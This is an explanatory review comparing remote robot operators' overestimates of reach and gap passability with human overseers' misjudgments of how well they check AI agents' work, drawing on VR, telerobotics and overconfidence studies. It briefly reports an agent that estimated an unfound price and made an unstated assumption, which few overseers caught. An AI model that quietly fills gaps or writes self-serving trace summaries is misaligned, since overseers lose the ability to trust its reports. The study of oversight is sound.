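# Do remote operators' overestimates of their own control carry over to people who supervise AI agents?

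## What is being compared, and what would count as carrying over?

Teleoperation means controlling a machine at a distance, usually through cameras and a hand controller. Bomb-disposal crews, surgeons and space agencies use it. The operator, who steers the machine, has to keep judging what it can manage from where it stands, and people who reach or drive through a screen or a headset often think they can do more than they can. The newer job of overseeing an AI agent resembles this one in some respects. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing and taking the actions itself, and its overseer watches, approves, corrects or checks its work. Overseers can also misjudge how well they do their job. Whether the operator's error has any bearing on the overseer's is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "carry over" means.

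### The two jobs

Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), in *Space Telerobotics*, describe remote control as a continuum from manual to supervisory control. In manual control, the operator drives a vehicle by joystick or moves a robotic arm directly. In supervisory control, the operator occasionally gives the machine goals or commands, watches it, and steps in only when needed. NASA used supervisory control for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity because a signal to Mars and back can take tens of minutes. The ground team sent a day's commands, the rover carried them out on its own, and the team then read the data it sent back.

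Overseeing an AI agent is near the supervisory end of that scale, while judging a robot's reach is near the manual end. The comparison therefore involves two changes, from steering to supervising and from robots to software, and either could prevent the overestimates from carrying over.

As an example of remote operation, *Can I Reach that?* (Murphy and Morison, 2016) describes an experiment in which twelve people viewed the camera feed of a simulated bomb-disposal robot. The camera was on a stalk above and behind the robot's arm. After some practice at touching targets with the arm, they judged whether targets at various distances were "reachable" or "unreachable". Each picture disappeared after three seconds.

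Reachability is an affordance, which is something an environment allows a given body or machine to do. The psychologist J. J. Gibson introduced the term (Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, 2007, *To afford or not to afford*). A cup 90 cm away can be within reach of one arm but not of a shorter one, so an operator judging reachability has to judge both the environment and the machine correctly.

The overseer's case comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save over four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The agent looked up prices and calculated a figure, which the overseer could check using an action trace, the record of steps,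 reasons and screenshots that the agent displays. In six of the twelve completed runs, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and three of the six overseers noticed.

Nobody in the aquarium task has to ask "can I reach that?", but the overseer faces a similar question, roughly "would I have caught it if this were wrong?". The trace gives the overseer some chance of catching an error, and the overseer has some capacity to use that chance. The word "affordance" could be extended to cover this, but the definition shouldn't assume that the extension is legitimate, because that is part of what needs to be argued.

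Overseers' opinions of their own checking also affect how they check, because someone who feels vigilant but isn't has no reason to look again. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish feeling vigilant from being vigilant. They use "effective oversight" to mean recognising when work needs a closer look and re-engaging at that moment.

### What "overconfidence" runs together

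Suppose a robot's arm reaches 80 cm, the target is 90 cm away, and the operator says the target is reachable. That mistake can have quite different causes.

The operator may have misperceived the scene. *Interface Transparency Issues in Teleoperation* (2020) explains that projecting a deep space onto a flat display from a single camera compresses depth, so distances look shorter. An operator who knows the arm's length to the centimetre and judges their own ability accurately can therefore still be wrong about whether the arm will reach a target. In *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (2021), Dufek, Xiao and Murphy had 31 expert operators do four tasks in a simulator from 30 different camera positions. The best group of viewpoints led to 87% to 100% fewer errors than the worst group, depending on the task. Those errors were collisions and falls rather than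 mistaken beliefs about reach, but they are hard to attribute to overconfidence when moving the camera removes most of them.

The operator may instead have misjudged their own ability, counting the machine as part of themselves. For example, they may see correctly that the target is 90 cm away but believe the arm reaches 95 cm. They would then wrongly answer "reachable", just as they would if they had misjudged the distance, so a yes-or-no reach test cannot tell the two errors apart. The experimenter has to ask separately how far away the target looks.

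Overconfidence is a separate problem because it concerns how sure someone is of an answer. An operator who is 95% sure on every trial but right on only 70% of them is overconfident, whatever caused the mistakes.

These problems have counterparts in oversight, though the boundaries between them are less clear. In the aquarium task, the agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because the agent brought it up. An overseer who never sees an assumption has something like a scene problem. An overseer who skims past the estimated youth price on the screen but is sure they read everything important has an ability problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that agents often write commentary and closing summaries into the trace. Unlike someone viewing a camera image, the overseer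 is therefore partly reading the agent's own account of itself.

People can miss errors without misjudging their own checking. One of the twelve AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew when they were not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when really busy they might not realise they weren't checking. Both would miss the youth price error, but only the second would be wrong about their own checking, and a study that counts only missed errors would not distinguish between them.

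Psychologists have a standard way of dividing up overconfidence, which cuts across the one above. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three things:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better, or can do more, than is true. A student believes they got five quiz answers right and got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you are better than others. A student guesses that hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her.
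- Overprecision is being too certain of what you believe. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and do the same for other such questions, the ranges contain the truth less than half the time.

The operator's error is overestimation, which Moore and Healy define to include overestimating one's "level of control". Overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others, matters here mainly because its absence can be mistaken for an absence of overestimation. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score while ranking themselves below others, so overseers who say their colleagues are probably better at oversight may still overestimate how much they catch.

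A second problem is how researchers ask about confidence. About three quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy reviewed asked about one item at a time ("how sure are you that this answer is right?"). Too high a figure then reflects both overestimation and overprecision, and the two cannot be separated. Moore and Healy's remedy is to ask about a whole set of items. An overseer could be asked, for example, "of the ten faulty runs you just reviewed, how many did you catch?"

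### Two measures

The judged-to-actual ratio is the limit a person thinks they have, divided by their real limit. Above 1 is overestimation. With invented numbers:

The arm can reach 80 cm, but its operator believes it can reach 92 cm, an overestimate of 15% (92 ÷ 80 = 1.15).

The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, so a gap of zero means that the two agree on average. Again with invented numbers:

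Mean confidence over ten reviewed runs: 85%. Correct verdicts: six of ten, or 60%.
Gap: 85 − 60 = 25 percentage points of overconfidence.

The two numbers can't be compared directly, because 1.15 is a ratio of lengths and 25 points is the gap between a feeling of certainty and a hit rate. A ratio can be calculated for overseers if they are asked what share of faulty runs they believe they catch. For example, someone who believes they catch eight in ten, but whose detection rate (the share of real errors they catch) is five in ten, has a ratio of 1.6.

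The ratio shows where a person draws the line between reachable and unreachable, but not how consistently they draw it. An operator could have a perfect ratio of 1.0 and still misjudge many individual reaches. Murphy and Morison measured this inconsistency as the width of the zone in which answers were mixed. The zone averaged 0.84 arm lengths when the picture had few depth cues and 0.44 when it had many.

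The calibration gap depends heavily on which items the test includes. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on number sense and probability judgments, notes a long-standing objection that overconfidence arises partly because researchers pick tricky questions, and that it often shrinks or disappears when questions are sampled at random from ordinary life. The objection also applies to agent oversight. An experimenter who fills half the test with well-hidden faults will find a larger gap than the same overseers would show in a normal working week.

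### Three meanings of "carry over"

**Carrying over could mean that the same people err in both settings.** An operator who badly overestimates their control of the arm would also badly overestimate how well they review an agent's work. To show this, a study would have to measure the same people's errors in both jobs and find that the errors correlate. Searches on neighbouring topics found no such study.

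The closest study, West and Stanovich's *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence* (1997), did not involve robots or AI. In it, 123 students took a knowledge test and played a game of motor skill, predicting their score before each round of the game. The students were overconfident on both, but their overconfidence on one was only weakly correlated with their overconfidence on the other. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) gives the correlations from that study as between .07 and .24.

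Li and colleagues then ran their own test on 381 baseball fans, who forecast games, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights. The average correlation between overestimation on one task and overestimation on another was .12, so one explains between 1% and 2% of the variation in the other. When 138 of the fans came back ten months later, they overestimated their weight-guessing score by 3.6 points out of ten and, in the same sitting, underestimated their score at identifying blurred pictures by 3.2. Whether they overestimated or underestimated themselves depended mostly on the task.

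Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, take the opposite view. They grant that single measures correlate modestly, but argue that many measures together reveal a stable "core overconfidence" in each person. Both findings can be true, just as one exam question can predict another poorly even when the exam as a whole is reliable. But the claim about operators and overseers is that one particular task predicts another, so the small correlations are the better guide. A study would need roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve in each of their studies, and Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 in their main experiment.

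Such a study would also have to measure error as well as confidence. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared confidence across four mental tasks and found correlations mostly between .21 and .39. People who feel sure about one thing tend to feel sure about others, and this can happen even if their errors in judging themselves are unrelated.

Overestimates of control could carry over in the sense that the same mechanism produces them in both remote operators and people who supervise AI agents. Evidence for this has to come from interventions that change the suspected cause and test whether both errors change. If the mechanism affects everyone about equally, the correlation between a person's errors in the two roles could be near zero even though the cause is shared.

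Moore and Healy offer one candidate. Their model describes someone who has finished a quiz and not yet seen the score. This person started with an expectation and now has a gut feeling about how it went, and the best estimate is a blend:

estimated score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × gut feeling

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it grows as the gut feeling gets less reliable. Suppose people expect to score 5 out of 10, w is 0.4, and their gut feelings are right on average. Someone who scored 2 will then estimate 3.2, and someone who scored 9 will estimate 7.4. Poor performers overestimate their scores and good ones underestimate theirs, not out of vanity but because a reasonable person with weak information would follow Bayes's law. Moore and Healy cite the same pattern in studies of control, where people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when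 they have a lot.

This fits an overseer who has just finished reviewing a trace and will not learn for weeks whether the verdict was right. It fits an operator less neatly, because operators judge whether they can reach something before they try, so we have to assume that a look at the camera feed serves as the gut feeling. If the model holds for both, it makes two testable predictions. Outcome feedback, meaning news of whether a judgment was right, should shrink both errors, and making either job easy enough should turn overestimation into underestimation.

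A mechanism this general would link reach errors to almost any hard task, including trivia quizzes, so carry-over would be true but not very informative. Distance compression is specific enough to be interesting, but it cannot operate on a written trace. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much of the reach error remains after accounting for the distorted view.

In West and Stanovich's study, students who stayed overconfident in the motor game after feedback showed them their mistakes were also more overconfident on the knowledge test than students who had adjusted. If anything carries over from one task to another, it may be the failure to learn from mistakes more than the initial overconfidence.

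**The two errors only look alike.** This is the default reading, because people can misjudge themselves in only two directions, over or under, so two overestimates are weak evidence of a connection. The reading would gain support if the same kind of remedy worked for one group but not the other. For example, a better camera angle might correct operators' judgment while a clearer screenshot leaves overseers' self-assessments unchanged. Near-zero correlations between the two errors in the same people would also support it, provided the study was large enough to detect a real correlation.

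These readings have different practical consequences. If the same people err in both settings, an employer could screen overseers with a ten-minute reaching test. If the errors share a mechanism, the training that works for operators would be worth using with overseers. If the errors are only superficially alike, teleoperation research can suggest experiments to run on overseers, but any conclusions about overseers would have to come from those experiments.

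## How much do people overestimate their reach in virtual environments?

People overestimate how far they can reach even without a headset, so a figure from a virtual environment means little without a real-world figure to compare it with. In the usual experiment, a person sits facing a flat surface while an experimenter shows them objects at various distances straight ahead. Without moving, the person says whether they could reach each one. Coello (2005), in *Spatial context and visual perception for action*, puts the typical overestimate at about 10% of arm length, so someone with a 70 cm reach would think they could reach objects up to about 77 cm away. Gagnon, Rohovit and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Feedback on Estimates of Reaching Ability in Virtual Reality*, give a range of 10% to 30% for real-world studies, depending on the method and how it restricts the reach. In the few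 studies of overhead reaching, people typically underestimated their reach by 10% to 20%.

### Why people misjudge a real arm

Posture is the best-known explanation. De Grave, Brenner and Smeets (2011), in *Judgments of reachability are independent of visuomotor adaptation*, point out that experimenters often keep the participant's trunk still, sometimes by strapping it to the chair. In daily life people lean and twist when they reach. When asked whether they can touch a cup, they may answer for the whole body, while the experimenter scores the answer against the arm alone. Coello, Bartolo and colleagues (2008), in *Perceiving What Is Reachable Depends on Motor Representations*, report that the overestimate shrinks but doesn't disappear when people may use the torso, so at least some of the 10% may reflect a false belief about reach rather than a misunderstood question.

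*Estimating reachability* describes two experiments that also support the posture explanation only in part. Lying on one's back reduced the error for objects at one's side, which fits the explanation. But the error grew for objects above the head, perhaps because people normally hold back when a reach could unbalance them. Yet standing on one leg, which makes balance worse, did not make 12 other participants selectively more cautious. Objects moving towards people also seemed reachable from farther away than objects moving away, which has little to do with posture, so no single factor explains all of these results.

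The background may also lead people to overestimate their reach, because many of these experiments take place in the dark or against plain black, where targets tend to look closer than they are. Coello describes a test in which eight people looked into a mirrored box and judged dots near the limit of their reach. They placed that limit 15 mm too far out against a dark background and 1 mm short against a background of random dots. The background matters, but 15 mm is only about 2% of a 70 cm reach, so a dark background can't account for a 10% error by itself.

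Coello also tested a woman, G.L., who could see normally but had lost her sense of touch and limb position almost everywhere below the nose. She overestimated her reach by 73 mm against the dots and by 108 mm in the dark. Darkness added 35 mm, and most of the other 73 mm presumably came from the missing feedback from her arm. She is only one patient, but her results may be relevant to people who steer a robot, since they can't feel its arm either.

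The size of the error also depends on how experimenters ask. Weast and Proffitt (2018), in *Can I reach that? Blind reaching as an accurate measure of estimated reachable distance*, had people look at a target, close their eyes and touch the place where it had been, or point to it if they thought it was out of reach. The overestimate fell from the usual 10% to about 2%, and accuracy improved from trial to trial even though people couldn't see or feel whether they were right. The larger bias did not disappear entirely, since people often reached for targets that were too far away, in a pattern that resembled the usual 10%. Still, much of the error seems to arise more when people state what they can do than when they move. An overseer's opinion of their own checking is also a stated judgment, so the 10% figure is more relevant here.

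### An experiment in a headset

Gagnon and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed data from 18, excluding four because of a software error and one because of inadequate initial measurements. Each participant wore an HTC Vive Pro headset and stood on marked footprints. They could see their feet and the hand controller, but not their arm. A red ball on the controller's tip marked the end of the hand. The program first measured how far they could actually reach forwards and upwards. They then entered a virtual copy of the Great Hall from Harry Potter, where a small golden ball moved forwards and back and a broomstick moved up and down.

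Participants did two kinds of trial. In an adjustment trial, they kept their arms at their sides and used a touchpad to move the target to the farthest point they thought they could touch. For forward reach, the target started once at the participant's own position and once at twice their real reach, and Gagnon and colleagues averaged the two distances the participant chose. In a feedback trial, the program put the target a fixed proportion beyond or short of the participant's real reach, and the participant said whether they could reach it and then tried.

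Everyone began with two adjustment trials. They then completed four blocks, each with two feedback trials followed by two more adjustment trials. In the first block, the feedback targets were 30% beyond and 30% short of the person's reach. The margin narrowed to 20%, 10% and 5% over the next three blocks.

Before any feedback, the judged-to-actual ratio for forward reach averaged 1.22. It fell to 1.13 after the first block, reached 1.08 after the third and ended at 1.03, so eight real reaches removed most of the average error. The spread between people hardly changed, though, with a standard deviation of 0.15 at the start and 0.14 at the end. An average close to 1 can hide quite a few people who still put their limit 10% or more too near or too far. (What kind of feedback corrects the error, and whether the correction carries over to other tasks, are matters for later.)

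Participants' yes-or-no answers were right every time when the ball was within reach, but only 49% of the time when it was beyond reach. At 5% beyond reach, only a third of participants were right. The perfect score on near targets is weak evidence of accurate judgment, because someone who says yes to everything would also get it. Similarly, an overseer who approved every run would be right about every sound one.

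The low score at 5% is roughly what we would expect from the ratios. Those trials came last, when participants on average still placed their limit at 1.08 times their real reach, so a ball at 1.05 was within the reach they believed they had. The errors on more distant balls are harder to explain. With 18 people and one unreachable ball per block, 49% comes to 35 right answers out of 72. Ten of those were for balls 10% too far away and six were for balls 5% too far, which leaves 19 right answers out of 36 for balls 20% or 30% out of reach. For someone with a 70 cm reach, those balls were 14 or 21 cm too far away, and participants said they could reach them almost half the time.

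Estimates of overhead reach began at 1.06 times actual reach, dipped to 0.96 and settled at about 1. The same people, in the same headset, overestimated one kind of reach by 22% and overhead reach by 6%. This difference is hard to explain by a general overconfidence that people bring to every task. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their baseball fans, whose errors depended mostly on what they were estimating.

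Gagnon and colleagues did not test their participants outside the headset, so the study cannot show directly how much the headset added to the overestimate. They noted that 22% was more than some real-world studies had found and offered distance compression as one possible reason.

### Distance compression

Headsets, like the flat camera images that operators use, tend to make distances look shorter than they are. Researchers often measure this by blind walking, in which a participant looks at a target on the floor, closes their eyes and walks to where they think it was. People usually stop at about the right place in real rooms but stop short in headsets. Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer (2023), in *Perceiving distance in virtual reality*, cite an average of 74% of the intended distance across 78 articles from 1993 to 2012, and about 82% for the newest headsets. Kelly's (2023) meta-analysis,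 *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality*, also points to better accuracy in modern headsets than in older ones.

The improvement is uneven. *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2* reports an experiment in which 93 people judged distances of one to five metres, some in a real classroom and the others in a virtual copy of it:

| | Real classroom | Quest | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
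| Stated distance, as a share of the true one | 94% | 82% | 75% |
| Distance walked blind, as a share of the true one | 88% | 68% | 70% |

The four headset figures average 74%, no better than the figures for old headsets. People also fell short in the real classroom, so the headset didn't cause all of the loss. Dividing each headset figure by the matching classroom figure gives between 77% and 87%, a fairer estimate of the headset's effect. The same paper lists results for other modern headsets, which range from 66% to 102% of true distance for the HTC Vive and from 75% to 104% for the Oculus Rift. With that much variation, you can't infer much from the headset model about the compression in a given experiment.

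Nobody has fully explained the difference, and Creem-Regehr and colleagues conclude that none of the known factors accounts for all of it. Higher resolution doesn't seem to help, since the Quest 2 did no better than the lower-resolution Quest. Creem-Regehr and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which perceived distances shrank by about half whatever the quality of the graphics. Headset weight seems a more likely cause. In *On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation*, a meta-analysis of work from 2014 to 2024, Kurpinar, Doğan and colleagues (2025) found that weight was the significant factor. Creem-Regehr and colleagues also point to field of view.

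### Putting the two errors together

Suppose that people overrate their arm by 10%, as they do at a real table, and that a headset shows them distances at 90% of their length, which Gagnon and colleagues call typical of newer devices. For someone with a 70 cm reach:

Suppose a person can reach 70 cm but believes they can reach 10% farther, or 77 cm. If distances in the virtual environment look 10% shorter than they are, a target that looks 77 cm away is actually 85.6 cm away (77 ÷ 0.90). The person would then judge targets to be within reach at up to 1.22 times their actual reach (85.6 ÷ 70, or 1.10 ÷ 0.90).

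So this person judges their reach to be about 86 cm. The result matches what Gagnon and colleagues measured, but it only illustrates how two modest errors can combine and doesn't test the cause. Other pairs of numbers give the same ratio of judged to actual reach. A person who judges their arm's length perfectly but sees distances at 82% of their true length also has a ratio of 1.22 (1.00 ÷ 0.82). So does a person who sees distances perfectly but overestimates their arm's length by 22%, which is within the range that real-world studies have found.

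The calculation is also right only if compression shortens the perceived distance to the ball but not the remembered length of the arm. This may not hold, because the participants had just seen the controller at full stretch in the same headset. If they remembered its end position as a point in the virtual room, compression would have shortened the distance to that point as well as the distance to the ball. The two effects would then cancel and leave 1.10.

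Overhead reach gives a rough check. If people normally underestimate it by 10%, the same 10% compression would bring the ratio of estimated to actual reach to 1.00 (0.90 ÷ 0.90). If they normally underestimate it by 20%, the ratio would be 0.89. The ratio measured in the headset was 1.06, which is higher than in the real world, as compression predicts, but by more than 10% compression would produce. Gagnon and colleagues note that there are few visual cues to distance straight up and that tilting the head back in a headset is awkward, so other factors may also affect overhead estimates.

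### Close up, the pattern can reverse

Most research on distance compression concerns targets that people would have to walk to. Creem-Regehr and colleagues largely confine their review to space beyond arm's reach, out to about 30 metres. Within arm's reach, people can use cues that fade after two or three metres, such as the angle at which their eyes turn inward, so a compression figure measured at five metres may be wrong at 70 cm.

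In some experiments, people judge close targets to be farther away than they are. In *Influences of Experience and Visual Cues of Virtual Arm on Distance Perception*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested 53 students in an HTC Vive and rescaled the results as if every arm were 60 cm long. Students with a normal virtual arm adjusted the length of a virtual bar to match the distance to a target 48 cm away. They set it to about 60 cm at first, and to 53 cm after touching targets with the virtual arm. In a second experiment, with 60 students, the average estimate for the same target was 64 cm when a plain disc represented the hand and 55 cm when students saw a whole arm.

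Seeing 48 cm as 60 cm is an overestimate of about 26%. In the calculation above, that would make people underestimate their reach (1.10 ÷ 1.26 = 0.87), the opposite of what Gagnon and colleagues found with a similar headset. The method may partly explain the difference. The bar was also a virtual object, to the participant's left, so anyone who misjudged its length would have seemed to misjudge the target.

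Guzsvinecz, Perge and Szűcs (2023), in *Examining the Results of Virtual Reality-Based Egocentric Distance Estimation Tests*, asked people to estimate distances of 25 to 160 cm in numbers instead. The 72 people who wore a Gear VR, a headset built around a phone, underestimated distances between 40 and 130 cm and overestimated the distance at 25 cm. Most people's forward reach ends within the range they underestimated, so the result supports compression as a cause of reach errors, at least in that headset.

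The other 157 people used an ordinary desktop display. On average, they slightly overestimated every distance, but by less than 10% at 40 cm and beyond, and most of the errors were not statistically significant. A flat screen therefore doesn't necessarily make distances seem shorter, which matters for operators who use one. Differences between the two groups' results may not be due to the displays alone, because the groups came from different universities and one typed its answers while the other spoke them.

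Hornsey, Hibbard and Scarfe (2020), in *Size and shape constancy in consumer virtual reality*, avoided asking about distance. Participants held a real tennis ball and adjusted a virtual one until it seemed the same size and shape. The same image on the eye can come from a small object nearby or a larger one farther off, so the size they chose reveals how far away the ball looked:

perceived distance = displayed distance × felt size ÷ displayed size

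For example, if someone has to make a virtual ball at 50 cm 10% larger than the real one before it seems the right size, it must look about 45 cm away (50 ÷ 1.10). Hornsey and colleagues found that perceived distance rose more slowly than displayed distance, and that the effect was equal in the HTC Vive and the Oculus Rift. In this pattern, near things look too far away, far things look too near, and people judge some distance in between about right. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern with carefully calibrated screens and with real objects, so not all distance compression comes from headsets.

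This helps reconcile the conflicting results. Compression inflates a person's judged reach only if their fingertips extend past the crossover point. In the Gear VR, the crossover was between 25 and 40 cm, well inside arm's length. In the study by Yang and colleagues, it must have been beyond 72 cm, because even a target at that distance looked too far away.

### Changing the arm

People's beliefs about the length of their arm, the other half of the judgment, are also easy to shift in a headset. Lin, McLatchie and Linkenauger, in *The Influence of Perceptual-Motor Variability on the Perception of Action Boundaries*, gave 21 people a virtual arm that was 50% longer or 50% shorter than their own. After 54 attempts to touch targets with it, the arm disappeared and they moved a dot to the farthest point they thought they could reach. Their estimates were 67 cm after using the long arm and 50 cm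 after using the short one. The long arm was three times the length of the short one, but the estimated reach was only about a third greater, so people adjusted only partly to the new arm.

When the arm changed length at random from one attempt to the next, the same people put their limit at 63 cm, much nearer to the long-arm figure. Over three experiments with 68 people, estimates after a changeable arm were on average 5 cm below those for the long arm and 13 cm above those for the short one, even though the two lengths came up equally often across the experiments. Lin and colleagues suggest that people tend towards the longer estimate because there is no penalty for a failed reach. Gagnon and colleagues' participants also faced no penalty for wrongly saying they could reach.

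If people overestimate their reach because mistakes do little harm, they should be more careful when a mistake looks dangerous. Lin and Linkenauger (2021), in *Perceiving action boundaries for overhead reaching in a height-related situation*, had people reach up for the rungs of a ladder while standing either on the edge of a virtual rooftop or on the ground. The rooftop groups gave lower estimates, averaging 2.32 m against 2.55 m in one comparison and 2.12 m against 2.92 m in the other. But different people took part in each setting, and the two ground groups differed by more than 30 cm although they stood in the same virtual square. Because groups doing nearly the same thing differed that much, I would not put much weight on the rooftop effect.

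De Grave and colleagues changed only where the hand appeared to be. Six people in a dark room held a cube they couldn't see and watched a virtual image of it, shifted 5 cm away from them or towards them. They overestimated their reach by 7.1 cm when the image was shifted away and by 2.3 cm when it was shifted closer. But people whose hand movements adapted more to the shift did not change their reach judgments more. As in Weast and Proffitt's experiments, people's judgments of their reach are partly separate from how they control the arm.

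### How much of the error belongs to the headset?

A ratio of 1.22 means that people overestimated their reach by 22%. The headset could account for about 12 percentage points of that, slightly over half, if the real-world overestimate is the usual 10%, but none of it if the real-world figure is at the top of its range. The overhead result suggests that the headset does contribute, because people overestimated both kinds of reach by more than they usually do at a real table or shelf, and a restrained trunk would not obviously cause that. About half is therefore a reasonable guess for the Vive Pro experiment, but the share isn't constant across displays. A flat screen might add almost nothing, and a display that makes near targets look too far away could even reduce the overestimate.

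A better estimate would require the same people to judge their reach in a real room and in a virtual copy of it, and to say separately how far away each target looked. Until someone does that, only the ordinary overestimate of about 10% might have a counterpart in overseeing AI agents, and posture probably explains some of that too.

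## Do operators of real remote robots overestimate what they can do?

Studies of real remote robots mostly concern gaps rather than reach, because operators of rescue robots have had trouble judging gaps. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, rescue teams sent small robots with cameras into the rubble of the World Trade Center. *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation* (Butler, 2008) describes how operators struggled to tell whether a robot would fit through a hole, or to distinguish twisted metal from a firefighter's boot. The robots "got stuck, a lot", Keith Jones of Texas Tech University recalls in *Practice can make search-and-rescue robot operators more accurate*, a research summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

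A robot can get stuck even if its operator wasn't overconfident, because a rescuer looking for survivors may reasonably send it into a hole that it has only an even chance of getting through. Researchers therefore have to ask operators what they believe before the robot moves, and they have asked about two things. Passability is whether the robot is narrow enough to fit through the opening. Driveability is whether this operator can steer it through without hitting the sides. Only driveability depends on the operator's own skill, so people can judge passability even for a robot they will never drive.

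### Will the robot fit?

Many of the passability experiments took place at Clemson University, where Kristin Moore, Joshua Gomer, Christopher Pagano and others studied the problem from about 2006. In one of several that Butler recounts, Moore had people watch, either directly or through a camera on the robot, as it drove two metres towards an opening and stopped 1.5 metres short. She widened or narrowed the opening step by step to find the width at which people changed their answer about whether the robot could pass. People were slightly too cautious when they watched directly, rejecting openings that were wide enough, but through the camera they accepted openings that were too narrow.

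Fune, Moore, Gomer and Pagano tried the camera at three heights. The robot needed an opening of 58 cm to get through without touching either side, but on average people thought it could manage with much less:

| Camera height | Narrowest opening judged passable | Real limit ÷ judged limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.8 cm | 1.21 |
| Middle | 50.9 cm | 1.14 |
| High | 50.7 cm | 1.14 |

This ratio divides the real limit by the judged one, the reverse of the ratio for reach, so that overestimates still come out above 1. Overrating a robot here means naming too small a gap, whereas for reach it means naming too large a distance.

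People made the worst judgments with the lowest camera, which was at a height common on rescue robots. This may be because people judge size partly by comparison with their own eye height. Butler cites an experiment by Mark (1987), who attached 10 cm blocks to people's feet and asked them how high a seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were still their normal height. People watching through a low camera may make a similar mistake. If they treat the picture from a camera 100 cm up as the view from 110 cm, everything will seem 10% bigger and farther away than it is. But people using the two higher cameras were still off by about 7 cm, compared with 10 cm for the lowest, so raising the camera removed only about 30% of the error.

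### Does the gap look too wide or the robot too small?

People might accept an opening that is too narrow because they think the robot is smaller than it is or because they think the opening is wider than it is. The Clemson results are mixed on which mistake they make. In one experiment, people judged whether the robot could pass and then slid wooden blocks apart to show how wide the opening looked. Their settings were accurate both in direct view and by camera, which suggests that they misjudged the robot's size. In another, 12 students again accepted narrower openings by camera than in direct view, but they also reproduced the openings as wider than they were.

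Seeing part of the robot seems to help people judge whether it can fit through an opening, perhaps because it gives the picture a scale. When the Clemson researchers angled the camera so that no part of the robot was visible, people's judgments were less accurate and less consistent, and they could no longer indicate how wide the opening was.

Butler tested this further with 32 students and a toy Hummer under a foam box 39.5 cm wide. Half of the students watched videos from a camera at the back of the box, with the robot's front end in the picture. The other half watched videos from a camera at the front, with the robot out of sight. A second copy of the robot stood on the floor beside them for reference. The openings ranged from 15 to 105 cm, and the students slid a marker along a track to show how wide each one looked. On average, the openings looked about 5 cm wider to the students who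 couldn't see the robot. Butler's best-fitting lines were:

Robot visible: judged width = 0.769 × actual width + 8.45 cm
Robot hidden: judged width = 0.775 × actual width + 13.52 cm

An opening exactly as wide as the robot would therefore look 38.8 cm wide with the robot visible and 44.1 cm wide with it hidden. With the robot hidden, an opening of only 33.5 cm would look wide enough. Even an operator who knew the robot's exact width would then accept openings 6 cm too narrow, a ratio of robot width to opening width of 1.18.

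The same lines imply that the students judged wide openings to be narrower than they were. Their estimates switched from too wide to too narrow at about 60 cm with the robot hidden and about 37 cm with it visible. People who judge a series of sizes often pull their answers towards the middle of the series, and the average opening here was 50 cm. That alone might make a gap the width of this robot look wider than it is. If the robot had been 80 cm wide, the students might have been too cautious.

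The pull towards the middle doesn't explain the 5 cm difference between the groups, since both saw the same openings. But each group had only 16 students, and Butler's analysis treated more than 1,800 estimates as if they were independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Widths were also easier to judge in the laboratory than they would be in a collapsed building. Several students said they judged the width by the position of the panels or the wrinkles in the curtain above the opening.

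### Other cameras and vehicles

*Distance Estimation in a Telepresence Scenario Using a 360° Monoscopic Camera* (Weidensager, Brade and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias with a vehicle 60 cm wide. Sixteen people, most from the researchers' university, watched the camera's picture in a headset and could drive to within a metre of a gap before saying whether the vehicle would fit.

When the gap was 56 cm, which was 4 cm too narrow, participants wrongly answered that the vehicle would fit 40 times out of 64 (62.5%). When the gap had 5 cm to spare, they wrongly answered that it wouldn't fit only 3 times out of 64 (4.7%). Because more than half of the answers accepted the 56 cm gap, the typical limit must have been below 56 cm, so the ratio was above 1.07 (60 ÷ 56). Weidensager and colleagues note that the result agrees with *Perception of Robot Passability With Direct Line of Sight and Teleoperation*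 (Moore, Gomer and colleagues, 2009), a later article from members of the Clemson group.

The bias also appeared with a full-sized car. In *Vision System Testing for Teleoperated Vehicles*, McGovern and Miller (1989) tested people driving a remote-controlled Jeep Cherokee at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Afterwards, participants watched a recorded approach to a pair of columns. When the picture stopped, they estimated the distance to the columns and said whether the Jeep would fit between them. Those who misjudged the clearance tended to think the gap was wider than it was.

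A wrong "yes" had little consequence for the people in these tests. Butler's students only watched recordings, and participants in the Sandia clearance test answered from videotape. An operator who would have to climb into the rubble to retrieve the robot might answer differently.

### Why distance compression doesn't explain the gap errors

The people in the Jeep study typically overestimated distances too, which is the opposite of the distance compression that headsets produce. The two overestimates fit together, because a gap that fills a given part of the picture will look wider if it seems farther away:

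apparent width = actual width × (apparent distance ÷ actual distance)

For example, a 60 cm gap that is 3 metres away but seems to be 2.7 metres away should look 54 cm wide. Compression should therefore make people too cautious about gaps, even though it makes them too optimistic about reach. This means it can't have caused both the 22% overestimate for reach in a headset and the 21% overestimate for gaps seen through the lowest Clemson camera. If the picture caused both, it must have made distances look shorter in the headset and longer through the camera. The alternative is a cause that doesn't depend on the picture, such as a readiness to say yes when a mistake does no harm.

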